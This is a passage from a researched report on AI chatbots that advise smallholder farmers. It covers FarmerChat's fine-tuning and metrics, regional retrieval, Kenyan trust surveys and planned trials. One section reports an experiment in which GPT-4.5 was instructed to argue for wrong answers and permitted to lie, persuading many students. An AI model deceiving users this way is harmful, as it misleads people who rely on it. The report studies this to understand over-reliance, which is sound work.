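| Choose among four mango diseases, with notes and photographs | Claude Sonnet, May 2026 | 97.5% |

Accuracy differed widely between the crops in these averages. With past cases, Sonnet 5.5 got 78% of the new mango photographs right but only 20% of the corn. Models are particularly weak on rare diseases. *AgriChain* (Mahmood, Yu and Anwer, 2026) trained a small model that diagnosed 73.1% of test photographs correctly, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its F1 score was only 0.466 when every disease counted equally, so it must have done much worse on uncommon diseases than on common ones.

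A diagnosis that is right 57% of the time can still be worth following. Suppose a fungicide costs 20 and saves 100 worth of crop if the diagnosis is right. Compared with doing nothing, the farmer gains 37 on average, and by the break-even rule she would gain from any diagnosis that is right more than 20% of the time. This calculation holds because a farmer who sprays the wrong fungicide usually loses little more than its price. It doesn't hold if the recommended treatment is to pull up the plants, or if she could cheaply find out more before spraying.

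A ranked list of possible diseases should be safer than one verdict, because it is more likely to include the right disease and gives the farmer a reason to check. The evidence is indirect. Roy and colleagues' software chose four past cases to show the model with each photograph. For the seven crops whose new photographs came from an image library called Bugwood, at least one of the four cases had the right disease about two-thirds of the time, while the model's single verdict was right about 55% of the time. If farmers had received those four cases as a list, they would have had to pick the right disease at least 82% of the time when it was listed (0.55 / 0.67) to do better than the verdict. Farmers given only names are unlikely to manage that, and some might buy a product for every disease on the list. They would have a better chance if each name came with a sign to look for, like the black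 specks.

The list would also have left out the right disease a third of the time. When that happened in Roy and colleagues' tests, the model tended to do worse than it did without any past cases, apparently because the wrong cases misled it. A farmer could be misled in the same way, so a list needs to include the possibility that none of the diseases is right, along with where to send a sample.

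## Generic answers in Bihar and how specificity was measured

A farmer who knows what is wrong with a crop can still get an answer too general to use. In March 2026 Digital Green, the non-profit behind the FarmerChat advice service, published a method for getting fuller answers from a cheap language model. It tested the method on farm questions from Bihar, a largely rural state in eastern India. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of facts from experts' answers that the model's answers included. It also raised the share of the model's statements that matched nothing in the experts' answers, and the test can't show how many of those statements were wrong.

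### Too vague, or right for somewhere else

Generic farm advice is older than chatbots. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) remembers a weekly television show that gave the same advice to millions of farmers across India in the 1980s and 1990s. A chatbot answers one farmer at a time, so it could give more specific advice, but its answers can still be too general in two ways.

The answer may leave out what the farmer needs in order to act, as in Singh and colleagues' example "apply fertilizer appropriately".

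An answer may also include every detail but suit a different place. November is a good time to sow wheat in Bihar but several weeks late in Kansas.

A farmer can see that an answer without a dose is incomplete, but he is much less likely to notice that a dose or date comes from another region, because the answer looks finished. Pushing a model to give more detail can therefore turn a vague answer into one meant for another region, unless the model knows where the farm is.

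### Seven markers of a usable answer

Singh and colleagues define specificity with seven markers and illustrate them with a vague answer and a usable one. The vague answer recommends organic inputs and tells the farmer to "apply regularly for best results". The usable one recommends treating a field of chillies with jeevamrit, a fermented mixture of cow dung, urine, sugar and pulse flour.

| Marker | Vague answer | Usable answer |
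|---|---|---|
| Action | Use, apply | Apply |
| Crop, pest or product | None | Jeevamrit, chillies |
| Place | None | Clay-loam soils of Patna, Bihar |
| Time | None | Every 20 days from June to October |
| Quantity | None | 200 litres per acre |
| Condition or comparison | None | Works better than chemical fertilizer alone |
| Reason | None | Adds microbes that make nutrients available |

The vague answer scores one out of seven and the usable one scores seven. To count as specific, a statement needs the action marker and at least two others.

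That standard is easy to meet. "Spray your chillies in July" would pass because it has an action, a crop and a month, but it doesn't name a product or a dose. A sensible rule for pesticide advice would always require the crop, the product and the quantity.

The markers also record only whether a detail is present, not whether it is true. An answer recommending 2,000 litres of jeevamrit per acre would still score seven. The usable answer earned its comparison marker by claiming that jeevamrit works better than chemical fertilizer alone, a claim with little evidence behind it.

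Oddly, the paper doesn't report scores on these markers for any model it tested. It gives only indirect evidence that fine-tuning made answers more specific. The tuned model's answers contained more of the facts that experts had included, many of which were presumably doses and dates.

### How Digital Green trained the model

An earlier version of the service relied on retrieval. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe a system that searched a library of farm documents and used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn the results into an answer. It ran in Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and eight Indian states, including Bihar. The new method instead trains the facts into the model, in four steps:

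1. Experts correct answers. Software groups similar questions from farmers, and the team gives priority to the 20% or so of question types that make up 70% of the total. Four experts with five to ten years' experience score a model's answers and rewrite them, adding locally approved products and Bihar's planting dates. This produced 11,966 corrected answers.
2. A language model splits each corrected answer into single facts, such as "apply the first 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice". It merges duplicates and flags conflicts, and experts review the serious ones. The result was 110,723 facts, about nine per answer.
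3. The team fine-tunes a model to produce the right list of facts when it receives a farmer's question.
4. A second model turns the list into a friendly reply of 150 to 300 words. Its instructions forbid it to add anything that isn't on the list.

The third and fourth steps let the developers improve accuracy and tone separately. They can also check the list of facts before the second model turns it into a reply. In one failure the paper describes, the second model received three facts about spraying for brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice, and added neem oil and spiders as alternatives. A developer can catch such additions by comparing the reply with the list.

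But the list itself has no such check. The experts verified the facts in the training data, while the tuned model generates a new list for each question. The paper calls this step "fact retrieval", although the model doesn't look anything up. The list can therefore include a dose that no expert has seen, and the second model will word it as warmly as the rest.

Training also makes facts harder to update. If India bans a pesticide, the operator of a retrieval system can delete one database entry, but Digital Green would have to correct its facts and retrain its model. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that pesticide approvals and pest resistance change within one to three years. They didn't compare their method with retrieval.

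The tested system is similar to one that many farmers use. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reported in February that FarmerChat had more than a million users in five countries and used fine-tuned models like GPT-4o Mini.

### Recall, precision and contradiction

To score an answer, the researchers split it into single facts and have a language model compare them with the experts' facts for the same question. Recall and precision work as in the Bengali test, but with facts instead of chemicals. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer's facts that match one of the experts' facts. A contradiction is a fact in the answer that conflicts with what the experts wrote, such as a different dose of the same product.

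Suppose the experts' answer on brown planthopper contains five facts:

- spray imidacloprid at 0.5 ml per litre of water
- aim at the base of the plants
- spray in the early morning or late evening
- wear gloves and a mask
- don't harvest within 14 days

A model gives four facts. It recommends the same insecticide at the same dose and tells the farmer to aim it at the base of the plants. It also suggests draining the field for three or four days and using nitrogen fertilizer sparingly. Two of these facts match the experts', so recall is 40% (two of the experts' five facts) and precision is 50% (two of the model's four).

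Nothing in this answer is wrong. Draining the field and limiting nitrogen are both standard advice against planthoppers, but these experts didn't mention them. A precision of 53.3% therefore means that 46.7% of the model's facts had no match, not that 46.7% were false. An unknown share of the unmatched facts was false.

Now suppose the model recommends 5 ml per litre, ten times the experts' dose. Recall falls to 20% and precision to 25%, and the answer contains a contradiction. The correct answer and the dangerous one differ by a single fact, so an occasional tenfold overdose will barely change average recall and precision, and contradictions need a separate count.

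Matching an expert's answer doesn't prove that advice will work. Brown planthoppers in parts of Asia have become resistant to imidacloprid, so a model could match the expert's answer exactly and still recommend a spray that fails.

The comparison is also looser than the exact dose audit in the Bengali test. Under the comparison's instructions, "plant wheat during late autumn" counts as a match for "sow wheat in November", so an answer can lose detail and still get credit. The instructions are stricter about fertilizer. An answer that tells the farmer to apply urea after transplanting but omits the dose and the day is rejected.

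### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers kept 1,197 questions out of training and used them for the test. These are the results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024:

| Training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| About 12,000 expert-corrected examples | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| 42,000 mixed examples | 39.3% | 54.0% |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% |
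| 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% |

The mixed sets add examples that software produced from documents, videos, web searches and other language models. Adding a moderate number of these made the model worse, and at 62,000 examples its recall was lower than with no fine-tuning. A developer who pads a small expert dataset with generated answers could easily end up with a worse model.

An average expert answer contains about nine facts. The untuned model's reply would include two or three of them, and the reply from the model tuned on expert corrections would include four or five. Tuning improves the answer, but it would still leave out about half of what an expert would have told the farmer.

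Some of the gain probably comes from learning how these particular experts write. The test questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so training had given the tuned model thousands of examples of which facts the experts tend to include. The untuned model had no examples to show whether an answer should include the spraying time, the gloves or the reason for the treatment. It might have scored better if the prompt had included a few complete answers.

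Digital Green developed the system, wrote the reference answers and ran the test. It also had four agronomists compare answers without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the tuned GPT-4o Mini in 203 of 308 comparisons (66%). They couldn't declare a tie. Each question went to only one agronomist, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. Fuller answers may also have an advantage in such comparisons, even if one of the extra details is wrong. User surveys in Kenya address the separate question of whether farmers trust the service.

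The ten untuned models date from 2023 to 2025 and are all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on farm data matters more than size, partly because two very large models, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2, did worse than the small tuned one. But only about half of what those two wrote was relevant to the question, which suggests that they had trouble with the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42.1% recall without fine-tuning on farm data. A strong model of late 2026 might well exceed 50%, and nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise.

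### Three contradictions against six

To check for the most dangerous errors, Singh and colleagues examined answers to 200 pesticide questions. The fine-tuned models, with the second model wording the reply, had a contradiction rate of 1.4% (about three cases), compared with 3.2% (about six) for untuned models. If both systems were equally reliable, nine contradictions would split at least this unevenly by chance about half the time. The researchers call the result preliminary.

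The check also misses some serious errors. Its rules don't count a different method for the same goal as a contradiction, so it can fail to flag a wrong claim about a product the experts never mentioned. If the experts recommended hand weeding for sesame and a model recommended fomesafen, the herbicide that killed the crop in Anhui, the answer would probably pass. About half of the tuned model's facts had no match in the experts' answers, and the check provides little evidence of whether those facts were correct.

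### Is leaving something out worse than adding something wrong?

Fine-tuning on expert corrections lowered GPT-4o Mini's precision by 11 percentage points. Singh and colleagues call this acceptable because omitting a dose or a safety precaution "poses greater risk than including a marginally imprecise recommendation". This argument is a little unfair because it compares a serious omission with a trivial addition.

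The scores allow a rough calculation of what the farmer gains and risks. For an expert answer with nine facts, fine-tuning adds about 2.2 of the experts' facts to the model's reply. It also adds about 2.7 facts that match nothing. Call the value of one more expert fact G, the loss from one more false fact L, and the share of the extra unmatched facts that are false w. Fine-tuning helps on average if

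2.2G > 2.7wL

If a false fact harms the farmer as much as an expert fact helps him, fine-tuning is worthwhile unless more than about 80% of the extra unmatched facts are false. If a false fact does ten times as much harm, as a wrong herbicide might, the limit is about 8%. Nobody has measured what share of these facts are false. The calculation is approximate because the scores imply that fine-tuning more than doubled the number of facts per answer, while a footnote in the paper gives an increase of about 40%.

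The evidence on omissions is better in medicine. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in real cases that doctors had referred for advice, and compared AI systems' recommendations with the ratings. In results that include tests from 2026, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, whose average scores for harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while their scores for harm from wrong advice were no higher than 0.61.

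These results support Digital Green's concern about incomplete answers. Omissions cause more of the severe errors in medicine, but this could be because models omit things more often, not because each omission does more damage. The balance between omissions and wrong advice may also differ on a farm. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of Wu and colleagues' cases. A farmer who does nothing about weeds usually loses part of his crop, while one who sprays the wrong herbicide can lose all of it. But a bad planthopper outbreak can destroy an untreated rice field.

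The two kinds of error also overlap, since herbicide advice for cassava that leaves out the timing can lead a farmer to damage the crop. Digital Green's scoring treats that omission the same as a missing explanation of why the herbicide works. Wu and colleagues give severe errors more weight than mild ones when they calculate precision and recall. A test of farming advice could do the same, with the most weight on products, doses, timing and conditions for safe use.

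Digital Green's results also suggest that developers can avoid the trade-off. The model trained on 130,000 mixed examples beat the untuned one on both recall and precision.

### Why a detailed error can do more harm

Detailed advice is easier to follow, whether it is good or bad. A farmer who reads "5 ml per litre" can spray right away, while one who reads "use a suitable insecticide" has to look at a label or ask someone for the dose, and may discover a mistake in the process.

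Every added detail is also another chance to be wrong. If a model gets the product, the dose and the date right 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. That is below the 91% a farmer needs when a wrong spray could lose ten times what a right one would gain. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, a 2025 study of general-knowledge questions, found the same trade-off when its method made models' answers more accurate by making them less specific.

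Digital Green's training favours precise values over hedged ranges, and its instructions for extracting facts exclude disclaimers such as advice to consult an expert. The second model can add a line about calling an extension officer, as it does in the paper's sample reply. But the farmer can't tell from a general line at the end which number is doubtful. The notice in the Anhui farmer's app had the same weakness.

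An experiment with rice advice in Japan shows how a model can add numbers that its data don't support. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 an analysis of yields from 28 fields in Fukushima. They had it write advice for farmers and revise it ten times, running new analyses before each revision. Twelve crop scientists scored every version from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, without knowing the order in which the versions were written.

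The first version recommended "shallow flooding during hot periods". The third revision recommended water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods, and protective covers if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days in a row. The average score rose from 3.68 to 4.91, and specificity improved more than any other quality.

However, the farm's data didn't include water depth and gave temperatures only as averages over whole growth stages, so the data couldn't have shown that 3 cm was better than 2 cm or that five cold days were too many. The model may have used general knowledge of rice, and the numbers may be reasonable. But the scientists gave their highest average score to advice whose most specific numbers didn't come from the farm's data.

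Further revision made the advice longer, more abstract and worse. By the tenth revision, the average score had fallen to 2.64, below where it started. Scores for discussing costs rose over the revisions even though the data included no costs, so a test that gives credit for economic details can give credit for invented ones.

One remedy is to make each statement only as specific as the evidence allows. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, split GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 general questions into 11,705 claims. Their software then kept each claim, replaced it with a less specific version or deleted it. The share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the answers kept about 94% of their detail by the paper's measure. Simply deleting doubtful claims did nearly as well.

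Replacing a doubtful claim could be more useful in farming than those results suggest. If a model's confidence in a dose is low, "use the dose on the label for rice" is less specific than a number, but it directs the farmer to a better source, whereas deleting the dose would leave the farmer to guess.

### Searching for local advice in North Carolina

None of this ensures that the details fit the farmer's region. To make them fit, Digital Green had local experts write the answers, which takes a lot of work for each new place. *AgriRegion*, the December 2025 system from Fanuel and colleagues, instead prioritizes local documents when it searches. The paper describes a knowledge base restricted to verified local extension services, but the collection of more than 70,000 documents also includes scientific papers and four textbooks used worldwide.

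The system splits the documents into short passages and scores each one on how closely its meaning matches the question and how near its region is to the farmer:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × 1/(1 + d)

Here d is the distance, scaled so that it is close to 0 inside the document's own region, and α sets how much distance matters. With α at 0.5, a North Carolina passage with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.80 for a local farmer. A passage with a similarity of 0.90 but a distance of 1 scores 0.70, so the local passage ranks higher even though it matches the question less well. The system gives the top five passages to a fine-tuned Llama model and tells it to assume the user farms in North Carolina.

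Fanuel and colleagues tested AgriRegion on 160 questions against four models without retrieval, all from 2023 or 2024. On a score for word overlap with the reference answers, AgriRegion got 0.82 and GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the others, got 0.70. The gap was widest on irrigation, at 0.79 against 0.58. AgriRegion's model scored 0.67 without any documents and 0.62 with random documents.

The paper's main claim is that AgriRegion reduces hallucinations by 10–20%, but the paper doesn't count hallucinations. The figure matches the relative gain in the answer scores, which also rise when an answer is worded more like the reference answer. The paper says people also rated the answers for truthfulness, but it doesn't give their ratings.

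The test also doesn't show that favouring local documents helped. The researchers varied the number of passages and tried random ones, but they never removed distance from the score, so the gain could come entirely from having relevant documents of any origin.

The sample answers suggest that many of the questions didn't depend much on region. AgriRegion and GPT-4 Turbo both gave 6.0 to 6.5 as the best soil pH for maize in the American Southeast. AgriRegion's answer added the words "including North Carolina", which would meet Digital Green's marker for place without making the advice any more local. A better test would use questions whose right answer varies by region and count how often each system gives the answer for the wrong region.

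Distance is also an imperfect guide to which advice applies. Bihar borders Nepal, and fields on either side can have similar soil and weather, so a planting date from just across the border may also work in Bihar. But each country approves its own pesticides, and a formula based on distance would rank a Nepali spray recommendation almost as highly as an Indian one. A service in Bihar would need to filter pesticide advice by country before ranking it by distance.

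## What farmers trust and act on in Kenya

Detailed advice helps only if farmers trust it enough to use it. In a 2025 phone survey of FarmerChat users in Kenya, 99% called the service's advice trustworthy, and about half had done something on the farm that at least partly matched a recent answer. But the survey didn't measure whether the answers were right. Experiments published in late 2026 suggest that people keep following a chatbot that is always wrong unless they quickly learn of its mistakes.

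### A survey of 450 FarmerChat users

In July and August 2025, interviewers for 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) phoned 450 Kenyan farmers chosen at random from a list of 7,131 people who had used FarmerChat at least once since January.

| Finding | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the advice very trustworthy | 82% | 421 farmers asked |
| Considered it somewhat trustworthy | 17% | 421 farmers asked |
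| Could not easily find a good alternative | 87% | All 450 |
| Remembered one of their last three questions | 96% | All 450 |
| Acted on the answer | 66% | 432 who remembered a question |
| Did something that matched it at least partly | 80% | 282 who acted |

60 Decibels' public summary, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, combines the first two rows into 99%. The 80% in the last row is easy to misread because it excludes farmers who did nothing. Of all 450 farmers, 49% did something that matched the advice.

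The interviewers could see each farmer's recent questions but not FarmerChat's answers. They reminded the farmer of a question and asked what he had done about it, and analysts later compared his account with FarmerChat's answer. This was sensible, because an interviewer who knew the answer might have prompted the farmer to repeat it.

A match doesn't prove that the advice changed anything. One farmer asked whether to spray vegetables in the morning or the evening. FarmerChat recommended either, so almost any choice would have matched, and the farmer sprayed in the morning. Another asked how many meals a dairy cow needs and later reported increasing the feed from 50 to 70 kg a day. FarmerChat had recommended two or three balanced meals a day and hadn't mentioned a larger amount.

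Some of the advice was clearly useful. One farmer wanted to kill the weeds in a field of Napier grass, a fodder crop, without harming the grass. FarmerChat recommended 2,4-D, a herbicide that kills broadleaf weeds but spares grasses, and told the farmer to follow the manufacturer's instructions for the dose. The farmer later couldn't remember the product's name but reported that the weeds had died and the Napier was fine.

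### What 99% trust leaves out

Digital Green was a partner in this study of its own service and supplied the list of names. Everyone on the list had used the service, and only 19% of the people in the sample took part in the 40-minute interview. Those who had tried the app once and disliked it were probably less willing to talk about it for that long. If only half of the people who didn't take part found the advice trustworthy, the share across the whole sample would be about 59%. The report's 4% margin of error doesn't account for this possible difference between people who took part and those who didn't.

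The respondents were also unusually well educated, since 51% had gone to a university or polytechnic. Less educated farmers might find the answers harder to follow and check.

The 87% figure also needs careful interpretation. A third of the farmers named extension workers among their trusted sources of information, and a quarter named the dealers who sell farm supplies. Many of them therefore had someone to ask, although that person was harder to reach than an app.

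The biggest gap is that nobody checked whether farmers trusted FarmerChat's right answers more than its wrong ones. If 5% of the answers were wrong and farmers acted on these as readily as on the right ones, about 14 of the 282 farmers who acted would have followed bad advice, and the survey results could look the same. 60 Decibels had the last three questions and answers for every user on the list, so agronomists could have graded a sample of them to find out.

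### Farmers who trust AI less

Another Kenyan study found much lower trust. For *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, Ng'ang'a, Grossi and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 120 farmers in four counties and had them evaluate advice written by AI. The farmers gave the advice 1.58 out of 2 for clarity but doubted its source, especially when it came by text message. They complained that the advice lacked local examples, and many preferred extension officers or local radio.

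The two studies' results probably differ so much because they asked different people. FarmerChat's users had chosen to use it and had received answers to their own questions, while the focus groups judged advice that researchers brought to them. Neither result represents Kenyan farmers in general.

Trust looks lower in the United States, at 24% in the MorganMyers survey. That survey wasn't limited to users of one service, which explains part of the gap with Kenya. American farmers also tend to have better alternatives. In *For Farmers, Are AI Chatbots Worth the Risk?* (Silverberg, 2024), a Florida chestnut grower said he was "horrified" at the idea of using ChatGPT as a source of knowledge because universities already publish so much strong research.

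Even so, American users may rely on a chatbot more than its developer advises. In 2024 Norm, Farmers Business Network's chatbot, carried a notice that it was not intended for real agronomic guidance. According to Silverberg, Norm's creator said in 2023 that people were treating it as an adviser and asking about fertilizer and herbicides.

### Do generic answers put farmers off?

Vague answers could erode trust in three steps. First, a farmer gets an answer with no dose or date and can't act on it. Then he notices that it doesn't mention his soil or district and concludes that the service has no information about his field. After a few such answers, he stops asking. There is reasonable evidence for the first two steps but little for the third.

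Farmers complain about vague answers. A 31-year-old man told 60 Decibels that FarmerChat's reply about poultry was "too general", and he was one of the few who wouldn't recommend the app. Collis and colleagues describe an earlier 60 Decibels study of more than 800 farmers in Kenya and Bihar, which covered five AI services, including FarmerChat. The main reason for not recommending a service was incomplete or less relevant information.

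But farmers may not act on advice for reasons that better wording wouldn't fix. In the earlier study, half of those who hadn't applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies. Even a very specific fertilizer recommendation may be useless to a farmer who can't afford the fertilizer. In the FarmerChat survey, 71% of the 137 farmers who hadn't recently applied any advice planned to do so later, and only about 1% considered the advice inaccurate.

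In the survey, 64% of farmers who found the answers complete were what 60 Decibels calls "meaningful users", compared with 11% of those who found them incomplete. A meaningful user would strongly recommend the app, had most of their needs met and credits the app with a much better season. The gap is less informative than it looks because all three criteria measure satisfaction, so farmers who were dissatisfied with the answers were likely to score low. Only 27 farmers found the answers incomplete, so the 11% is about three people. Seven of the 27 blamed generic recommendations.

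Some farmers wanted less detail. One complained that he had to find time to read a long reply about cattle when a few paragraphs would do. Of the 164 farmers who found some of the information hard to understand, 22% said there was too much of it.

Evidence also suggests that farmers will stay with fairly general advice for years. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied Ama Krushi, a free phone service in the Indian state of Odisha that sends farmers weekly recorded messages tailored to a few facts, such as their crop, location and type of land. Of the farmers with access, 94% engaged with it in the first year and 84% in the second. However, Ama Krushi calls the farmer, so staying with it takes less effort than thinking of a question and typing it. It also has a hotline where agronomists answer farmers' own questions within a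 few days.

Digital Green could test the third step directly by giving randomly chosen users vaguer answers and counting how many questions they ask over the following months. It could also get weaker evidence by checking its existing records to see whether users ask less after a vague answer.

### Advice based on the farmer's own soil

In a small pilot in Punjab, Pakistan, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026, *Kissan-Dost*) tested a chatbot that used readings from sensors in a commercial sugarcane field and a university vegetable plot. The sensors measured soil moisture, acidity, nutrients and other properties. A language model combined the readings with weather forecasts and farming manuals, and sent advice over WhatsApp as text or voice messages.

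Five people took part, two managers and three field workers, one of whom left midway for health reasons. At each site, the researchers spent 15 days observing how people worked. For the next 15 days they provided a dashboard with graphs of the readings, and for the last 15 they provided the chatbot.

Participants said they trusted the chatbot because it gave local details. A manager valued information from root depth, and a worker said its information about planting times in Pakistan "made me trust it a little bit". Before the pilot, the managers considered ordinary weather apps unreliable for decisions about a particular plot. Use at the university plot increased after the chatbot's early recommendations proved accurate.

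This fits the idea that specific advice builds trust but doesn't establish it. The dashboard showed readings from the same fields, yet participants had mostly stopped opening it by the second week. One worker said the numbers made no sense to him. Local data was therefore not enough without a plain-language explanation. Ali and colleagues also didn't test a chatbot without the sensors, which might have been just as popular over 15 days.

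Local readings can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. The chatbot warned that the spinach plot's soil was very acidic, with a pH of 4.3 to 4.7, and suggested "lime or neem oil to increase pH". Lime raises soil pH, but neem oil is a treatment for pests and some diseases and does nothing useful for acidity. The worker couldn't afford the treatment but called the advice "solid and correct". He remembered the neem oil as a spray for spots on the leaves, which is closer to its real use. The mistake did no harm here, but the chatbot could have recommended the wrong herbicide after the same accurate reading.

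### Following an assistant that is always wrong

Vague answers may drive users away, but farmers can come to rely too much on answers that are fluent and mostly useful, as Mr Wu did. There is a hint of the same problem in the Kenyan survey. Of the farmers who hadn't applied any of FarmerChat's advice, 79% said it had made them much more confident in their farming decisions, compared with 85% of those who had applied all of it. The survey asked about the last 30 days, so some of the first group may have applied advice earlier, but much of their confidence can't have come from seeing the advice work.

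In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's record affects whether people follow it. In the first three of their four experiments, American psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

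In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Switched, model always right before | Switched, model always wrong before |
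|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, it made no reliable difference whether the adviser had always been right or always wrong, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. With feedback, students followed the bad adviser less, but after seeing it get four questions in a row wrong, 61% still gave in to it on questions they were unsure about. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. People's survey answers about trust may therefore differ a lot from what they do.

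The instructions had warned students that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically, which is similar to the notice in Wu's app. Students without feedback still couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

A fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. Their trust in the model started high and fell when it made mistakes.

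These percentages don't carry over to farms. Jones and colleagues instructed the models to persuade people, while a farm chatbot usually has no such instruction. The students also had nothing to lose, whereas a farmer about to spray a whole field has a strong reason to hesitate. Participants who were very sure of a right answer were considerably harder to talk out of it, so a farmer who has grown maize for 30 years should be harder to mislead about maize than about a crop he is trying for the first time.

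The role of feedback probably does carry over. A farmer soon finds out if a herbicide kills his crop, but he may never find out that a fertilizer rate was wrong. Suppose yields vary by about 30% from season to season because of weather and pests, and a bad rate lowers them by 5%. He would need more than 500 seasons with the advice and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. Experience can therefore teach farmers whether to trust a chatbot on some questions, but not on all of them.

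Over-reliance can also spread beyond the user. In the Kenyan survey, 79% of farmers had shared FarmerChat's advice in the previous month, and a neighbour who hears it second-hand may not hear the conditions attached to it. Some users do check the advice, including one who told 60 Decibels that he confirms recommendations with the farm supply shop before applying them. Experts can also approve answers before farmers see them, as they did in a project in Ghana.

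### Would a confidence label help?

If farmers can't easily learn which answers are wrong, a chatbot could mark the doubtful ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. In June 2025, each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The researchers wrote right and wrong versions of each answer and added a confidence rating, a list of sources, both or neither.

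The gardening question was about caring for a snake plant, a houseplant that needs little water. The wrong answer recommended watering it every day and putting it in direct sunlight. Across all three topics, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Labeling an answer as high rather than low confidence made about as much difference to its rating as whether it was right.

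The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. Among participants who had seen a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell further when the wrong answer was labeled high-confidence. One visible mistake can therefore reduce trust in a service far more than one correct answer raises it. The study didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether they would have stopped using the chatbot or soon trusted it again.

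People interviewed for the same study also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A farmer who read a confidence label that way would be less likely to check a dose.

Farmers might respond more strongly than these participants, who looked at a screenshot and had no decision to make. But the small effect is a reason to doubt that a general label would have saved Wu's sesame.

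### The trials in Kenya and Ethiopia

Surveys can't show whether FarmerChat makes farmers better off, because its users may differ from other farmers. Researchers are now running two trials in which they randomly choose which villages get help with the app.

Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial covering about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half the villages, researchers help farmers install FarmerChat and advise them on how to ask questions. Half the villages in each group also get a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations. The main outcomes are use of extension services, farming knowledge and practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions, while productivity, income and food security are secondary outcomes. In some villages, users will also meet to compare their experiences, which could give them some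 of the feedback they need to judge the chatbot.

*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which covers 317 villages and about 2,600 farmers in Oromia, Ethiopia. The researchers divide the villages into three groups. In the first, extension agents learn to use FarmerChat. In the second, the agents also introduce it to farmers. The third group gets neither. The researchers will measure use of the app, knowledge, confidence, farming practices and productivity.

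Neither registration contains results. The Kenyan trial runs until March 2027 and the Ethiopian one until January 2028.

Trials of advice written by people suggest what to expect. Cole and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, India, and gave a random half access to Ama Krushi, a digital advice service. In follow-up surveys of the first 5,204 recruits, access raised the average harvest by about 4% and yield per hectare by 1.7%. Yield estimates from satellite images showed a gain in the first year but none in the second. Two of the four researchers worked for the organization that developed Ama Krushi, and a third sat on its board. An earlier review of seven digital services in Asia and Africa found an average yield gain of 4%.

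If FarmerChat's benefits are similar to Ama Krushi's, the Ethiopian trial will probably not detect them in farmers' revenue. Its designers calculate that the smallest change in revenue it can reliably detect is about 21%, five times the gain in harvest from Ama Krushi. Finding no clear effect on revenue would not mean the advice was useless. The trial is more likely to detect changes in farming practices, such as a rise of 3.5 percentage points in fertilizer use.

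Neither trial lists crop loss as an outcome, though Cole and colleagues measured it in theirs. In the second year, they asked farmers whether they had lost more than half of their rice. Access to the service made such losses 21% less likely in areas with too little rain, but access made no difference where rivers had suddenly flooded. A chatbot might prevent some severe losses in the same way while causing others, and a trial would measure only the net effect.

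Losses caused by bad advice are probably too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Suppose 5% of Kenyan farmers lose most of a crop in a normal season, and FarmerChat's advice ruins the crop of one more user in every 1,000. To detect that increase reliably, researchers would need about 750,000 farmers in each group. With 1,500 in each, the trial would probably detect the harm only if the advice ruined the crops of at least one user in 50. Yet if a service had a million users, ruining the crop of one in every 1,000 would mean 1,000 ruined crops a season.

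Investigating individual losses would work better. If researchers asked every farmer who lost a crop what advice they had followed, they could spot even one case like Wu's. But finding no such cases among 1,500 users would rule out only rates above about one in 500. The Ethiopian team already plans to combine household surveys with data from the app, so it could look up what FarmerChat had told each farmer whose crop failed.

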